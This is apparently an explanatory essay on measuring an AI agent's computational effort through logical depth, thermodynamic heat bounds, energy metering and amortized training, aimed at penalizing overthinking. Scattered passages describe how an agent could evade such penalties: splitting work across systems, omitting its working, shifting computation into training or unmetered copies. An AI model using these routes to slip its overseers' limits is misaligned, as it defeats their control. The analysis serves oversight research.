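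Bennett illustrates the slow-growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture, but under the slow-growth law this is very unlikely to happen quickly. If the flask contains a single bacterium, a culture can grow quickly, because the bacterium already has nearly all the depth of the culture and copying it adds very little.

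The length of the process's description matters when the process is an AI model. The heating agent's weights take up 128 billion bits, so the argument doesn't rule out the agent producing something deep very quickly, even at an s of many millions. The depth might come from the weights rather than the agent's latest run.

### Finding a prime factor

Suppose we are given N, the 2,048-bit product of two random 1,024-bit primes, and want to find one of the primes, q. A short program can try dividing N by every odd number, which may take about 2¹⁰²³ divisions. Faster methods exist, but no published method is practical on an ordinary computer. A program that stores q prints it almost immediately but needs about 1,024 bits.

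This calls for conditional depth, in which every program receives N as an input:

$$\text{depth}_s(q \mid N) = \min_p \{t(p) : U(p, N) = q,\ |p| \le K(q \mid N) + s\}.$$

K(q | N), the length of the shortest program that turns N into q, is small because a short factoring program exists. At s = 20, a program has no room to store q, so the factor is deep if factoring is as hard as it seems. At s = 100, a program could store the first 100 bits of q, but finding the rest by trial division would still take about 2⁹²³ steps. By s = 1,100, a program can store all of q, so the factor is shallow.

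Sunehag gives a simpler example in which a program tests every n-bit string until it finds the right one. If the program is given the first λ bits, it needs at most 2^(n−λ) tests. For the 40-bit hash in the heating-up game, knowing 20 bits reduces the search from about a trillion tests to about a million. Sunehag concludes that s must be small enough that substantial work remains.

The prime q is shallow on its own because it is almost as random as a string of coin flips. N is shallow too, since a program that stores both primes can multiply them quickly. Bennett notes that two shallow objects can be deep relative to one another. So if an agent gives us both N and q, we can't infer that it factored anything, because it may have chosen the primes first.

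### Reading an agent's effort from its answer

Suppose an operator chooses N, gives it to an agent and gets back q. The operator can check the answer with one division. The depth of q given N is the same whether the agent found the factor itself, used a tool or started a copy on another server. Depth therefore handles delegated work better than any other measure so far, because the operator doesn't have to find all the processors or decide which belong to the agent.

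The agent may still have copied q from a library of known factors. The answer is then evidence that someone did the computation, perhaps years ago, but the agent did almost none of it. Treating the library as another input solves this problem, because q is shallow given both N and the library. Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and many other deep objects are shallow relative to it.

Sunehag applies the same idea to the agent's own memory. He measures description length on a fixed reference machine and separately counts the work a particular system does from a particular starting state. His example is a chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess determine the whole table, but generating it takes extensive computation. An engine that already has the table only needs to look up a position. This method works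 only if the operator knows what the agent had at the start.

Depth also doesn't measure computation that hasn't happened yet. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if a computer that receives it as input starts a long computation that eventually ends. Such an object may be shallow. Bennett also distinguishes a system that is capable of complex behavior from one in which that behavior has occurred. An agent that writes a short search program and leaves it for someone else to run has produced an ambitious output, but the output's depth doesn't include the search.

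Like Kt, depth is a very poor measure of the computation behind a short answer, however long the agent deliberated. An answer of m bits is shallow when s is much larger than m. Naming the best of the 20 heating plans takes fewer than 5 bits, and a random guess has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the agent's choice.

An operator can partly avoid this by considering many answers together. If an agent correctly answers 1,000 hard and unrelated yes-or-no questions, luck isn't a plausible explanation, and the list of answers may be deep given the questions. The operator can also ask for the agent's working. Bennett points out that adding zeros or random digits to a string hardly changes its depth, so padding the working won't make it look deep. However, the agent can still hide how much work it did by leaving most of it out.

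Even a long output may hide wasted effort, because depth depends on the fastest suitable program and not on the one the agent ran. Sunehag discusses a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value is the sum of its own value and its right-hand neighbour's, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. After T steps, where T is a power of two, a cell equals the sum of just two starting cells:

$$a_i(T) = a_i(0) \oplus a_{i+T}(0).$$

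An agent that simulates every step needs about a billion updates to compute the values of a million cells after 1,024 steps, while an agent that uses the shortcut needs a million additions. Both produce the same output, so we can't tell from the output's depth whether the agent made the billion updates. Finding the shortcut also takes work, but Sunehag treats that as a separate task.

### Can anyone calculate it?

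No program can compute logical depth for every object. We can prove that an object is deep by running every candidate program for a limited time and finding a much shorter description of each program that prints the object, but this takes exponential effort. To prove that an object is shallow, we would have to show that some fast program that prints it has no much shorter description, which is impossible in general. This is a problem for an operator who wants to confirm that an agent did little computing.

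Bennett replies that we also can't prove that a particular long string is random, but we can prove that coin flips produce random strings with high probability. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, we can likewise prove that certain processes produce deep objects. Applying this to an agent would require knowing the process as well as the output.

*Feasible Depth* makes the definition easier to use by limiting the programs to finite-state machines or to polynomial time. In both versions, trivial and random sequences are shallow, and a slow-growth law holds. These versions classify infinite sequences, though, so they don't give a number for one answer. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a more practical approximation, which is to compress a string and time its decompression. An ordinary compression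 program wouldn't detect that digits came from pi, so this method would treat them much like random digits.

Like Kolmogorov complexity, depth depends on the reference machine. Antunes and colleagues note that running times can differ between machines by much more than a constant. Separating the reference machine from the agent, as Sunehag does, removes part of the problem. If a new reference machine changes description lengths by at most c bits, the depth at s lies between the old depths at s − c and s + c, provided s is at least c. With a 5,000-bit interpreter, this guarantee is useless for our single factor, which is already shallow at s = 1,100. For the factors of 1,000 different products, which take about a million bits to store, 5,000 bits would matter much less.

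### Recent uses in AI

Several recent papers on AI use the term "logical depth" for something simpler. *ReEfBench* (2026) tests language models' reasoning and defines the depth of a statement as the number of levels of deduction between it and the premises. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) counts the rounds of applying rules needed to reach a conclusion, or to run out of new conclusions. It trains models on problems with a depth of up to 6 and tests them at up to 12. An ordinary program can solve such problems almost instantly, so they aren't deep in Bennett's sense.

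*Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) proposes a computable "derivation depth", the fewest steps needed to derive a statement from its starting facts, and argues that it is proportional to Bennett's logical depth. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) connects the two under explicit assumptions, including that the total number of steps in a derivation is at most proportional to its number of levels. This assumption often fails when a derivation branches, just as total work can far exceed serial depth.

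Sunehag uses Bennett's own idea, but as a theoretical framework for AI systems. He cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that about 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, using about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. By his definitions, a successful run gives only an upper limit on depth, since a different run might have needed far less work. A lower limit would have to hold for every successful run that starts from the same state with an input of the permitted length. The starting state has also changed since that run. A paper posted the day after the proof's release used a language model to inspect the computer-checkable version and build on it to prove a further result.

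## Energy and heat as measures of computation

Energy use is easier to measure than logical depth, which nobody can calculate in general. Every physical computer needs energy, and a meter on the heating agent's server can measure it without access to the agent's program, its output or a decoding map. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* mentions energy use as one of several general measures that would probably put some penalty on thinking. It is harder to determine how much thinking a given amount of energy supports. Physics sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing information, but this doesn't imply a minimum for each step of thought.

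### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a certain amount of heat. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose a bit of memory is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty about its state, is k_B ln 2. Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0, whatever it was before. Only one state is now possible, so the entropy is zero.
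3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k_B ln 2.
4. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T.

Combining the last two steps gives the Landauer bound:

$$Q \ge k_B T \ln 2.$$

At 300 K, or about 27 °C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

In the modern version, the minimum heat depends on how much the entropy falls (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2023, *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*). If a bit is already 0 nine times out of ten, erasing it lowers its entropy by only 0.47 bits, so the minimum heat is about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules on average.

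Ordinary logic gates lose information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. With random inputs, the entropy falls from 2 bits to about 0.81. At room temperature, a gate that keeps only its output must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per operation on average.

### Computing without erasing

Engineers can design logic gates that lose no information. A Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c if both a and b are 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of a and b. Running the gate again restores the original three bits.

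A program made of such gates fills its memory with leftover bits, and erasing them would release the heat after all. In the 1970s Charles Bennett, who later proposed logical depth, found a way to clear them:

1. Run the program and keep a record of everything needed to undo each step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which removes the record without erasing it.

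Only the input and the answer remain. The method takes about twice as many steps as the original program, and the temporary record grows with the length of the run. Bennett later found a method that uses less memory but more time. Suppose we divide a run into 1,000 segments and save the program's state after each. The simple method runs 1,999 segments, forwards or backwards, and stores up to 1,000 states at once. If we instead group the segments in tens, and those groups in tens, we can clear most of the saved states along the way, so we store at most 28 at once but run 6,859 segments.

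A logical step therefore has no fixed minimum heat output. A real reversible machine would still lose energy to something like friction, but it would lose less per step the more slowly it ran. In the heating-up game, an agent with ideal reversible hardware and unlimited time could try all trillion inputs to a 40-bit hash without overheating and losing the prizes.

*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) reports that logical reversibility is enough to avoid the heat dissipation connected with Landauer's bound. But a logically reversible computation can still waste heat in other ways, as *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) points out. Wolpert and colleagues add that a computer eventually needs a new input, and overwriting the old one uses energy. The amount depends on the size of the input, not on how many steps the program took.

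### Deadlines and unexpected inputs

The Landauer bound allows a computer to use any physical process and take as long as it likes. Wolpert and colleagues call the bound almost useless for analyzing real computers, which have deadlines, clocks and fixed wiring. They recommend stochastic thermodynamics, a branch of physics that covers systems changing quickly and far from equilibrium. Its central quantity is entropy production, σ. For a computer in surroundings at a single temperature,

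$$\sigma = \Delta S + \frac{Q}{k_B T} \ge 0,$$

where ΔS is the change in the computer's own entropy, in units that make one bit equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. If σ is zero, the heat is exactly the Landauer minimum. Anything above zero is waste.

A deadline causes some of this waste. Under certain technical conditions, a computation that takes time τ must satisfy

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\left(\sum_x |p_0(x) - p_\tau(x)|\right)^2}{2A}.$$

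Here p₀(x) and p_τ(x) are the probabilities of state x at the start and end. A is the average number of jumps between physical states, including jumps that undo each other. Erasing a random bit changes the probabilities of 0 and 1 by ½ each, so the numerator is 1. If the erasure lasts long enough for an average of 10 jumps, σ is at least 0.05, which adds 7% to the Landauer minimum. If it lasts long enough for only one, σ is at least 0.5, which adds 72%.

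Unexpected inputs also cause waste. Suppose an engineer builds a device that erases random bits with no waste at all, and then gives it bits that are 0 nine times out of ten. The minimum heat for such bits is 0.47 times the usual amount, but the device still releases the full amount. The extra 0.53 is the mismatch cost. In general, this cost is

$$D(p_0 \| q_0) - D(p_\tau \| q_\tau), \qquad D(p \| q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

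where q₀ is the starting distribution that wastes least and q_τ is what it turns into. An ordinary digital computer can't avoid mismatch altogether. Its clock repeats the same physical process every cycle, while the probabilities of its states usually change from one cycle to the next.

Building a computer out of separate parts has a similar effect. If two bits always match, they have only one bit of entropy between them. Erasing them separately releases two bits' worth of heat, even if each eraser is perfect on its own.

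*Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) divides the total into the Landauer cost, the mismatch cost and a remainder. The first two don't require a full description of the hardware. *Thermodynamics of computations with absolute irreversibility, unidirectional transitions, and stochastic computation times* (2023) extends mismatch cost to programs whose running time varies with the input, and researchers have also applied it to decoders that correct transmission errors. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) gives only a lower limit on the energy needed to fit a line to data, because an exact figure would require more physical detail. A language model would be far harder to analyze. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* describes mismatch cost as powerful but cumbersome, because it depends on the probabilities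 of the whole system's states, not just on each gate.

### Heat and the number of steps

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, asked how little heat a Turing machine can release when it turns an input x into an output y. They considered every physical version of the machine whose heat a program could work out in advance. Apart from a constant, none of them releases less than

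$$k_B T \ln 2 \cdot K(x \mid y),$$

where K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that recovers the input from the output. The minimum depends on how much information about the input is missing from the output, and the number of steps doesn't appear in it at all. If the program for the exhaustive hash search and the hash itself take up 2,500 bits, K(x | y) can't be much more than 2,500. The formula then gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a search of about 10¹⁵ steps.

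The constant can matter a lot. Turning a random million-bit string into a million zeros would normally release at least a million bits' worth of heat. A device with that string built in can reversibly swap the string for the zeros and release none, because whoever built the device has, in effect, already supplied the information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat each run as a single change from input to output, so their model doesn't distinguish a machine that works through every step from one that looks up the answer. They expect realistic restrictions, such as a head that can interact only with nearby cells, to add heat at each step.

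### An agent that looks around

An isolated calculation can be undone except for its answer. The economist Robin Hanson argued that an agent often can't undo its calculations this way, because the world may change before the agent has finished using what it observed.

He imagined a robot with a reversible computer searching a maze for food. If the walls never move, the robot can record each wall it senses, find the food and retrace its route. On the way back, it compares each record with the wall it describes and undoes the measurement, so it has no records left to erase at the end.

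If a wall moves in the meantime, the robot can't undo that measurement, so it must either keep the record or erase it. The energy needed to erase it depends on how well the robot could have guessed the old position from what it can still observe. If it would have given that position a probability of 1 in 8, it has to erase 3 bits, which takes about 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. The robot can reduce how much it has to keep or erase by summarizing. When it reaches a dead end, it can undo its measurements as it backs out and keep only a note at the entrance.

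Achieving a goal can also require an agent to store or erase information. A robot that wants to stay outside the maze can't return to its starting point to undo everything, so it has to keep or erase some information about the way out. An agent that runs indefinitely with limited memory must eventually erase something. Nearby agents can exchange messages while erasing little information if they coordinate when to undo them. Hanson's analysis was preliminary, but he expected observing a changing world to require the most erasure.

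Even this heat is a poor measure of effort. On ideal hardware, the heating agent could read one gas price and deliberate about it for a year while releasing almost no heat. It might release more heat if it kept checking a price that changes every minute and never deliberated about it.

### From one bit to one answer

Today's computers use far more energy than these limits require. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, in May 2025. At the Landauer bound, that is enough energy to erase about 3 × 10²³ bits. The machines erased far fewer, since nearly all the heat came from other losses. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells from genetic instructions, come within a factor of ten of the bound, according to Wolpert and colleagues.

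The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh of Google's figure. The processors and memory that support them used 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for extra demand used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads used 0.02 Wh. A narrower measurement, which counted only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres, gave 0.10 Wh.

Neither figure was measured on a single prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and took the average for the model that served the median prompt. A single prompt that made this model generate a much longer chain of thought than usual would barely affect the result.

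*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to include servers and cooling but not idle capacity. The first two rows of the table are Google's figures, and the rest are Bahi's.

| Unit of work | Energy | Bits erasable at the Landauer bound | Idle machines | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 3.0 × 10²³ | yes | yes |
| Median Gemini prompt, AI chips only | 0.10 Wh | 1.3 × 10²³ | no | no |
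| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 4.3 × 10²³ | mostly no | yes |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | mostly no | yes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | mostly no | yes |

The figure for short answers is fairly reliable, since five estimates for typical chat systems agree within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning figure is weaker because nine of its ten estimates come from one modelling study. The coding-agent figure is also weaker. It multiplies token counts from one analyst's usage logs by an assumed energy per token, so it can't serve as an independent check on a token count.

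Other recent work has the same problem with boundaries. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) meters the chips directly but leaves out cooling, power-supply losses and idle periods. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) includes cooling and a factor for the wider fleet of machines, but estimates a request's energy from the server's power and the request's duration.

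The energy measured for an agent's computation also depends on whether the agent shares its chip. Suppose the heating agent's chip draws a steady 500 watts. If the agent runs alone, its 50-second answer uses 25,000 joules. If it shares the chip with 39 other agents, writing all 40 answers takes 126 seconds and uses 63,000 joules, so each agent's share is about 1,600 joules for the same 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Even then, the energy per operation would be enough to erase more than three billion bits at the Landauer bound.

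### Charging an agent for energy

If an operator penalized the heating agent for using energy, the agent could reduce the penalty by thinking less, but also in other ways. More efficient hardware would reduce it without changing the agent's thinking. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because of changes to the models, so the same energy limit would have allowed 33 times as many such prompts. Many chips also use less energy per operation at lower speeds, so an agent with plenty of time could slow down and do more computing for the same penalty.

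An energy meter can combine the energy an agent uses for computation with the energy it uses for physical actions. If the heating agent also controls a 2-kilowatt heat pump, the pump uses 100,000 joules in the 50 seconds that the agent takes to answer, so a penalty on total energy use would mainly discourage heating the house. A separate meter for the chip would help, but it would still combine the energy the chip uses to choose a plan with the energy it uses to carry it out. Neither meter would include the energy used by the copy on the second server, the energy used earlier to charge a battery, or the food energy used by the engineer.

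Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides power by performance instead. The measure is Φ = P/I, where P is average power and I is a weighted sum of the agent's scores on a set of tasks. Perrier assumes that I is at most αN, where N is the minimum number of irreversible bit operations and α is a constant. If the hardware uses F times the Landauer minimum, then over a time τ

$$\Phi = \frac{F N k_B T \ln 2}{\tau I} \ge \frac{F k_B T \ln 2}{\alpha \tau}.$$

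The assumption about N is doubtful. Perrier justifies it by arguing that an agent must merge possible futures and overwrite memories when it plans. But with Bennett's method, the agent could do the same planning and then undo it, so N need not grow with the amount of planning. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversibility holds.

Even if the bound is right, Φ measures efficiency, not effort. An agent that doubles its power and triples its score lowers Φ by a third. Penalizing a high Φ could therefore encourage an agent to try harder.

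### Charging for bit flips or negentropy

*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes a more direct penalty suggested by Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher. An AI would receive a small penalty for every bit that flips in the system, and the penalty would rise steeply as the amount of processing grows. The AI would have to weigh the expected benefit of more reasoning against this penalty. Kulveit thinks the penalty would work best alongside other ways of keeping an AI open to correction.

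Counting bit flips would detect computation in a reversible computer, which still flips bits even if it releases almost no heat. But the number of flips depends on the encoding. Counting from 0 to 7 in ordinary binary takes 11 flips because some steps change several bits, such as the step from 3 (011) to 4 (100), which changes all three. Gray code, which orders the patterns so that only one bit changes at a time, takes 7.

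The steep rise in the penalty also gives an agent a reason to divide its work. If the penalty is the square of the number of flips, one system that makes 100 flips incurs a penalty of 10,000, while ten systems that make 10 flips each incur a total of 1,000. The operator can prevent this only by finding all the systems and adding up their flips before squaring. The penalty might also make the AI worse at handling new situations. Looking up a stored answer takes few flips, so the penalty favours memorized answers over methods that generalize.

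An operator could instead measure the negentropy an agent uses up. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, and both a charged battery and a blank memory have it. This measure would count memory that the agent fills with leftover records, which an energy meter misses. But the amounts are tiny. Filling a gigabyte of blank memory with random data uses up negentropy worth about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at 300 K, and the heat pump uses that much energy in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. An agent that undoes its calculations also gets its blank memory back, so in principle a very long calculation could use up almost no negentropy.

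Energy is more useful for setting an upper limit on computation. Suppose no chip available to an agent can do more than 10 trillion operations per joule. If the agent has used 864 joules, it has done at most 8.64 × 10¹⁵ operations, whatever program it ran. This limit is reliable only if the agent has no more efficient hardware and no unmetered source of power.

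## Optimization stored in trained weights

Counting FLOPs only while the heating agent writes its answer leaves out the training of its model, which took about 4.5 billion times as many FLOPs as writing the answer. A decision can take little computation because an earlier computation already did most of the optimization.

Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways to find a good answer. In direct optimization, an agent searches for the best response in each new situation, as a chess engine does when it looks ahead. In amortized optimization, training produces a map from situations to answers, and the agent only has to apply it. The term "amortized" means that the computation done in training is spread over many uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to variational inference, a statistical method that looks for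 a simple probability distribution over the hidden causes of each piece of data.

Let f(y; x) be the cost of giving answer y in situation x. Direct optimization solves

$$y^*(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y; x)$$

separately for every x. Amortized optimization solves one larger problem in advance:

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[f(\hat y_\theta(x); x)\big].$$

Here ŷ_θ is a model with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network, and p(x) is the probability that situation x comes up in training. After training, the model can answer without evaluating f. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) notes that this training needs no ready-made solutions, because it only scores the model's own answers. A designer can instead solve many sample problems directly and train the model to reproduce the solutions.

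Suppose a controller sets the temperature of the water in a house's radiators according to the temperature outside. It could use direct optimization, simulating the house at 100 settings each morning and choosing the cheapest one that keeps the rooms warm. A designer could instead run those simulations in advance for 1,000 outdoor temperatures and fit a straight line through the best settings. This takes 100,000 simulations, but each later decision takes only one multiplication and one addition. Direct optimization would use the same total amount of computation after about 1,000 mornings.

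Amos gives a real example with images of handwritten digits. Solving 1,024 variational problems from scratch takes 8 seconds, while an amortized model finds solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. (He reports a 25,000-fold speed-up, though these rounded times give 20,000.) Many systems combine the two methods. For example, the radiator controller could start from the setting on the line and simulate five nearby settings.

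### Board games with and without search

Board games make the two methods easy to compare, because the same program can play with its search switched on or off. The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced as a program that had learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a cycle:

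1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts give a second set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.
3. The program picks a move according to π and continues until the game ends with a result z.
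4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. Apart from a penalty on large parameters, it minimizes

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

The first version played 4.9 million games in about three days. If a game lasts 200 moves on average, that required about 1.6 trillion simulations. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which trained similar programs on Connect Four and Pentago, omits the network updates from its compute figures because generating the games by search takes far more compute. Most of the computation in such training is therefore direct optimization, and the weights store its results.

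A larger version trained for about 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 with 5 seconds of search per move. Without search, it played the network's most probable move and was rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points lower. That is still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which searched on 176 GPUs in the same comparison.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network could learn chess from another program's search. They took about 530 million positions from human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, without parallel computing. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The resulting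 program scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without exploring what might follow.

The transformer earned a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that programs play on, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Memorization can't explain its strength, because the transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. Search did help a little, because Stockfish chose between the transformer's top five moves when all of them seemed to give more than a 99% chance of winning. Without this help, the transformer tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

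Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. A more recent program described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gains even more from search, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. Ratings in the table can be compared within a row and between the AlphaZero and Leela rows, but not between other rows.

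| Program | Network alone | With search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches |

Better network design has greatly reduced the computation needed to play chess without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose layout follows the geometry of the board. The network was trained on games in which Leela searched 600 nodes per move, and it reached a rating of 2374 with a single pass of 7.6 billion FLOPs. On the same scale, the 2024 transformer scored 2299 and used about 427 billion FLOPs per move, or 56 times as many.

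### How much training replaces how much search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training compute can replace compute spent on search during play. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He saved each network at several points in its training, then let networks trained on the 9 × 9 board search between 1 and 512 nodes per move. For a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed per move by a factor of about fifteen, until the search was down to a single node.

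At that rate, an agent that needs 225 nodes per move would need 15 after ten times as much training, and 1 after a hundred times as much. Jones had thought that search took much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

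More training is worth paying for only if the agent will make enough decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the total cost of a model that answers N queries as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{train}} + N \cdot C_{\text{test}}.$$

Suppose a Hex program takes 10¹⁶ FLOPs to train and uses 10⁹ per move. Training it ten times as much takes another 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and saves about 9.3 × 10⁸ per move, so the extra training reduces total compute only after about 96 million moves. If the program will play only one important game, searching more during that game would take far less compute.

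### Language models and distillation

For language models, the benefit of thinking longer varies more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extra tokens can let a small model beat a larger one on difficult reasoning problems, but that the gains depend on the task and on how the model searches and checks its work. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found small models among the most accurate for their compute because they wrote much longer reasoning. It also found that wrong answers used more compute than right ones, so a high compute measurement may only mean that the problem was too hard.

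*The Price of Reasoning* (2026) studied translation and found, in one comparison, that extra reasoning tokens lowered a standard quality score by just over one point. The best model reasoned both in training and in use, but adding reasoning to the training improved results only marginally and took more computation.

Developers can also use training to reduce later computation. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learns to suggest ideas that help another model solve problems. To score eight sets of suggestions for one training problem, the method generates 1,024 attempted answers and has a judge check each one. After training, the small model writes one set of suggestions per problem, which adds almost nothing to the computation used for the attempts. *TRACES* (2026) trains a classifier to detect when a model should stop reasoning. In most configurations, this saved at least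 as much computation in testing as the entire training process used.

Distillation can turn long reasoning into short answers. A teacher model reasons at length about many questions, and a student model trains on the questions and final answers without the reasoning. Suppose the heating agent's model writes 10,000 tokens about each of a million houses, then trains to give a 50-token recommendation directly. The reasoning takes 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and training on the short answers adds only a few times 10¹⁸. Excluding the compute used to read the question, each later recommendation takes 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs instead of 1.6 × 10¹⁴. The savings therefore match the compute used for distillation after about a million more houses.

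The student may be worse than its teacher, because a short answer leaves room for far fewer dependent steps. If some houses need the long chain, the student can do well on them only when they resemble its examples closely enough. Shrinking the network also reduces performance. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a much smaller distilled network had a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, 378 points below the original.

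### Charging training to a single decision

Suppose a model takes T = 10²⁵ FLOPs to train and c = 10¹⁴ FLOPs to generate each response, and gives n responses before its developer retires it. *Average attribution* assigns T/n + c FLOPs to each response. If the model gives 10¹² responses, training adds 10¹³ FLOPs to each, a tenth of c. If it gives only 10¹⁰, training adds 10¹⁵, ten times c. The total for one response therefore depends on how often other people use the model, and nobody knows the final figure until the developer retires it.

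*Marginal attribution* counts only c, the extra computation that the response caused. It equals counterfactual attribution if the default is that nobody asked the question, because the training would have happened anyway. *Full attribution* also counts the training computation T, for a total of T + c, on the grounds that the response needed all of the training.

| Rule | Charge if n = 10¹² | Charge if n = 10¹⁰ | Sum of the charges for all responses |
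|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | all the computation, counted once |
| Marginal | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | leaves out training |
| Full | about 10²⁵ | about 10²⁵ | counts training n times |

Only average attribution adds up to the computation that took place, but an agent could lower its average figure by giving billions of trivial responses. Under full attribution, the figure hardly changes with what the agent does, since a response ten times as long raises it by less than one part in a billion. The marginal figure follows what the agent is doing now, but a developer can lower it by moving work into training. For limiting an agent's effort, it is probably most useful to record the marginal figure and list the training total separately.

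Training and use can overlap. During training, each of AlphaGo Zero's searches chose a move in a game and produced a training example for the network. Anyone measuring the computation has to decide whether to count that search toward the game, toward the later network, or partly toward each.

The same rules are awkward to apply to people. Suppose someone spends 13,000 hours at school and then makes one considered decision a minute, 16 hours a day, for 50 years. That is about 17.5 million decisions, so average attribution adds less than 3 seconds of schooling to each. Full attribution adds all 13,000 hours to every decision, even a trivial one.

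Evolution is harder to account for because it isn't clear what to include. We could count the brain activity of every ancestor, or also that of all the animals that left no descendants, and we could divide the total among living people, everyone who has ever lived, or every species that shares the ancestry. If we count an AI's training but not a person's schooling and evolution, the comparison is lopsided. A language model also learns from text that people wrote, so full attribution would include their schooling and evolution in the model's total as well. Marginal attribution treats the AI and the person alike by excluding training, schooling and evolution. Recording an AI's training is still useful in practice because its developers can decide how much of it to do.

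### Does stored optimization make an agent milder?

Millidge argues that stored optimization keeps an agent close to the situations it trained on. On this view, an amortized agent repeats and generalizes what worked in training, while a direct optimizer with enough compute can depart arbitrarily far from its previous behavior. With unlimited compute, the direct optimizer would find the best answer, but the amortized agent would only model the solutions in its data more exactly. If a designer fits the radiator line to days between 0 and 15 °C, further fitting to the same days won't reveal the best setting at −20 °C.

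This argument is weaker if developers use the extra compute to generate new data. AlphaGo Zero started from random play with no human games, and its searches kept finding better moves than its network would have chosen alone. Its training data therefore didn't confine it to ordinary human play.

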